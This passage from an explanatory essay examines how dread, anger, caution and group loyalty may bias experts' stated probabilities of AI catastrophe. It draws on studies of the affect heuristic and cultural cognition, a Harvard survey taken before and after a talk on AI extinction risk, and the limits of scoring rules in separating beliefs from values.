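People may also use their feelings as evidence. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous nuclear power is can judge the danger by how they feel about it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) calls this the affect heuristic. If people use it, learning about a technology's benefits should make it seem safer, even if they learn nothing about its safety. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) confirmed this. It also found that people linked high risk with low benefit more strongly when they had less time for analysis.

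Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a passage about either the risks or the benefits of each and gave both ratings again.

| What the passage described | Average change in the other rating |
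|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks fell by 0.14, when the theory predicts a rise |

Reading about high benefits made the technologies seem safer, but reading about low benefits didn't make them seem more dangerous. The correlations in these studies (−0.74 in the original, −0.84 and −0.87 in the two new samples) look much stronger than the changes in the table. But the researchers calculated them from 12 group-level results, which hides most of the variation between individuals.

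Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". A question about the probability of a million deaths by 2030 is less likely to be misread in this way than a question about how risky AI is.

Loyalty to a group could have a similar influence. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call this cultural cognition, and have studied it mostly in public controversies such as climate change and gun control. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust. People therefore have a reason to accept evidence that supports their group's position and to find fault with the rest. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* describes Liu and Ditto's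 findings as consistent with this research. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto combine the two ideas in *What Is Right Is Right*. They suggest that people first come to see an issue as moral, then find factual reasons for their moral position, and then hear those reasons repeated by others on their side.

Group differences alone are weak evidence that values change stated probabilities. In the COVID-19 study, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative rated the risks 0.20 standard deviations lower, a bigger difference than the one due to motives. But conservatives and liberals had also read different news, and people who trust different sources can disagree about the facts even if nobody is protecting an identity. The same may apply to AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who read largely different papers.

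### What the mechanisms predict for AI experts

The table applies the three mechanisms to the two kinds of expert. Nobody has confirmed these predictions.

| Mechanism | Experts who care most about catastrophe | Experts who care most about present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding against the costlier error | Overstate catastrophe, because missing it would be so bad | Overstate discrimination, and understate catastrophe if they fear that it will take money and attention away |
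| Using feelings as evidence | Dread raises their estimates of catastrophe | Anger at AI companies raises their estimates of all AI harms, including catastrophe |
| Defending the group | Move towards the high estimates common among their colleagues | Dismiss catastrophe as the other camp's concern |

The probability of catastrophe stated by people who care most about present harms is the most useful number for telling the mechanisms apart. Anger at AI companies should raise it, while group loyalty and fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms should lower it.

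Researchers could also tell half the experts that a regulator will use their estimates and the other half that the estimates are only for a study of forecasting. If safety researchers in the regulator group gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, that would suggest they were guarding against the more harmful error. To test for group loyalty, researchers could tell half the experts that colleagues will see their names next to their answers. That test would be harder to interpret, because an expert might also expect a signed answer to have more influence on policy.

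Existing data can't show whether values change stated probabilities. For example, both caution and dread could explain why estimates of different risks were correlated in the 2022 tournament.

### From beliefs to priorities

Beliefs can also change priorities, and they should if people rank risks by expected harm. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured beliefs and priorities at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event.

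The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Priorities also changed. The share who agreed with the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

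The talk could have separately raised people's probabilities and the priority they gave the risk, for example by making extinction seem more vivid, so the study doesn't show that people gave the risk a higher priority because they thought it was more likely. Kestin and Soares did not report whether the people who raised their probabilities were the same ones who agreed more strongly afterwards. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

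Nearly everyone agreed with the priority statement at the start, so the question could detect little change. People can also agree with the statement without putting AI above anything else. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with it, and in a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their probability and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but professional researchers have usually heard the main arguments, so a talk like this would probably move them less than it moved the whole audience.

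Priorities may also fail to follow probabilities, as in Coleman and colleagues' experiment with a lesson on expected harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong fear makes people neglect probability altogether and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. An expert with such a fear of catastrophe might accept a much lower probability for it and still rank it first. A formula that multiplies her answers would then wrongly predict a change in her ranking.

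To measure how much beliefs influence priorities, researchers would have to change only experts' probability estimates. They could show randomly chosen experts a credible new forecast, higher or lower than their own, and ask all of them to divide a budget between preventing catastrophe and reducing discrimination.

### Scoring rules, other people's answers and separate panels

Proper scoring rules, which the 2022 tournament used for its nearer questions, reward honest forecasts. Under one such rule, a researcher pays $100 × (1 − (r − x)²), where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is p but reports r earns $100 × (r − p)² less on average than if she had reported p. If she believes 1% and reports 5%, this costs her 16 cents. An expert who thinks a higher number might save lives would happily give up that much.

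The rule fails completely for extinction because people can collect only the payment for survival, $100 × (1 − r²), where r is the reported probability of extinction. Anyone who wants the largest payment should report 0%, whatever she believes.

Paying people for accuracy can introduce a new bias when they have something at stake. Harris describes a 1966 experiment by Slovic in which participants picked one of five bags of coloured chips and estimated the probability of each possible mix. They would lose money if they had picked certain bags. When Slovic also paid them for accuracy, some deliberately overstated the chance that they had picked a losing bag, to protect themselves against the loss. An expert whose savings would shrink after an AI disaster could similarly overstate the chance of one, so that a forecasting prize would help offset the loss.

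Researchers can instead ask people to predict what others will say, as the tournament's organizers did for distant questions. They can check these predictions immediately, and an expert who wants to raise the alarm gains less by distorting a prediction about other people. But the method measures what the others report, including any bias. If everyone on a panel believes the probability is 2% but says 6% out of caution, a perfect predictor will answer 6%. These predictions are more useful alongside people's own forecasts, because comparing the two shows whether someone knows that their view is unusual.

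When Thomas and colleagues added a question about whether the mother had done something wrong, her reason for leaving her child alone influenced the risk estimates even more, as they explained in UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016). They had expected that giving people a separate place to express disapproval would keep it out of their estimates. A questionnaire on AI risks should therefore ask for probabilities before it mentions moral weights, preferably on an earlier day.

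A more thorough solution is to have different people supply the probabilities and the weights, as Hammond and Adelman did in their study of police bullets. Forecasters could estimate the chance of an attack, and a panel of citizens could decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death. Nobody could then adjust one number to fit the other. But the forecasters would still have their own values and would probably guess what their estimates were for. If the orchard results apply to them, they would be most cautious when they knew a government was about to act on their estimates.

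Separate panels could help a funder make a better decision, but they can't explain why two experts disagree, because the belief share depends on the probabilities and weights of the same people.

### How contamination would change the belief share

If values influence stated probabilities, the belief share will usually come out too high. Suppose Olga and Pavel would both give a pathogen attack a 1% chance if they judged only the evidence. Olga gives the attack a weight of 1,000 relative to biased hiring, and Pavel gives it 100. Their priorities would be 10 and 1, and the whole gap would come from their weights.

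But Olga dreads missing a real danger and says 2%, while Pavel worries that talk of pathogens will distract people from discrimination and says 0.5%. A researcher who multiplies each person's answers gets priorities of 20 and 0.5, a 40-fold gap. On a logarithmic scale, the fourfold difference in their stated probabilities appears to account for 38% of that gap, but the true share is zero because the difference came from their values.

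If Olga and Pavel now sincerely believe these numbers, adopting the same probability would close 38% of the gap. But that figure would still be misleading about how much of the gap new evidence could close. They disagree even though they have read the same evidence in the same way, and their values would also affect how they read the next report.

The error can also go in the other direction. Safety researchers might state low probabilities so that officials take them seriously, and ethics researchers might state high ones because they are angry at AI companies. If Olga said 0.5% and Pavel said 2%, their priorities would be 5 and 2, and the belief share would be about −150%. Their beliefs would appear to offset part of an even larger disagreement about values.

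Beliefs might influence weights as well. An expert who becomes convinced that extinction is likely may spend years thinking about it and come to care more about future generations. A survey would record her greater concern as a difference in values, even though it began with a forecast, and would understate the belief share. To detect this, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before they chose a field, and see whether their probabilities or their weights changed first.
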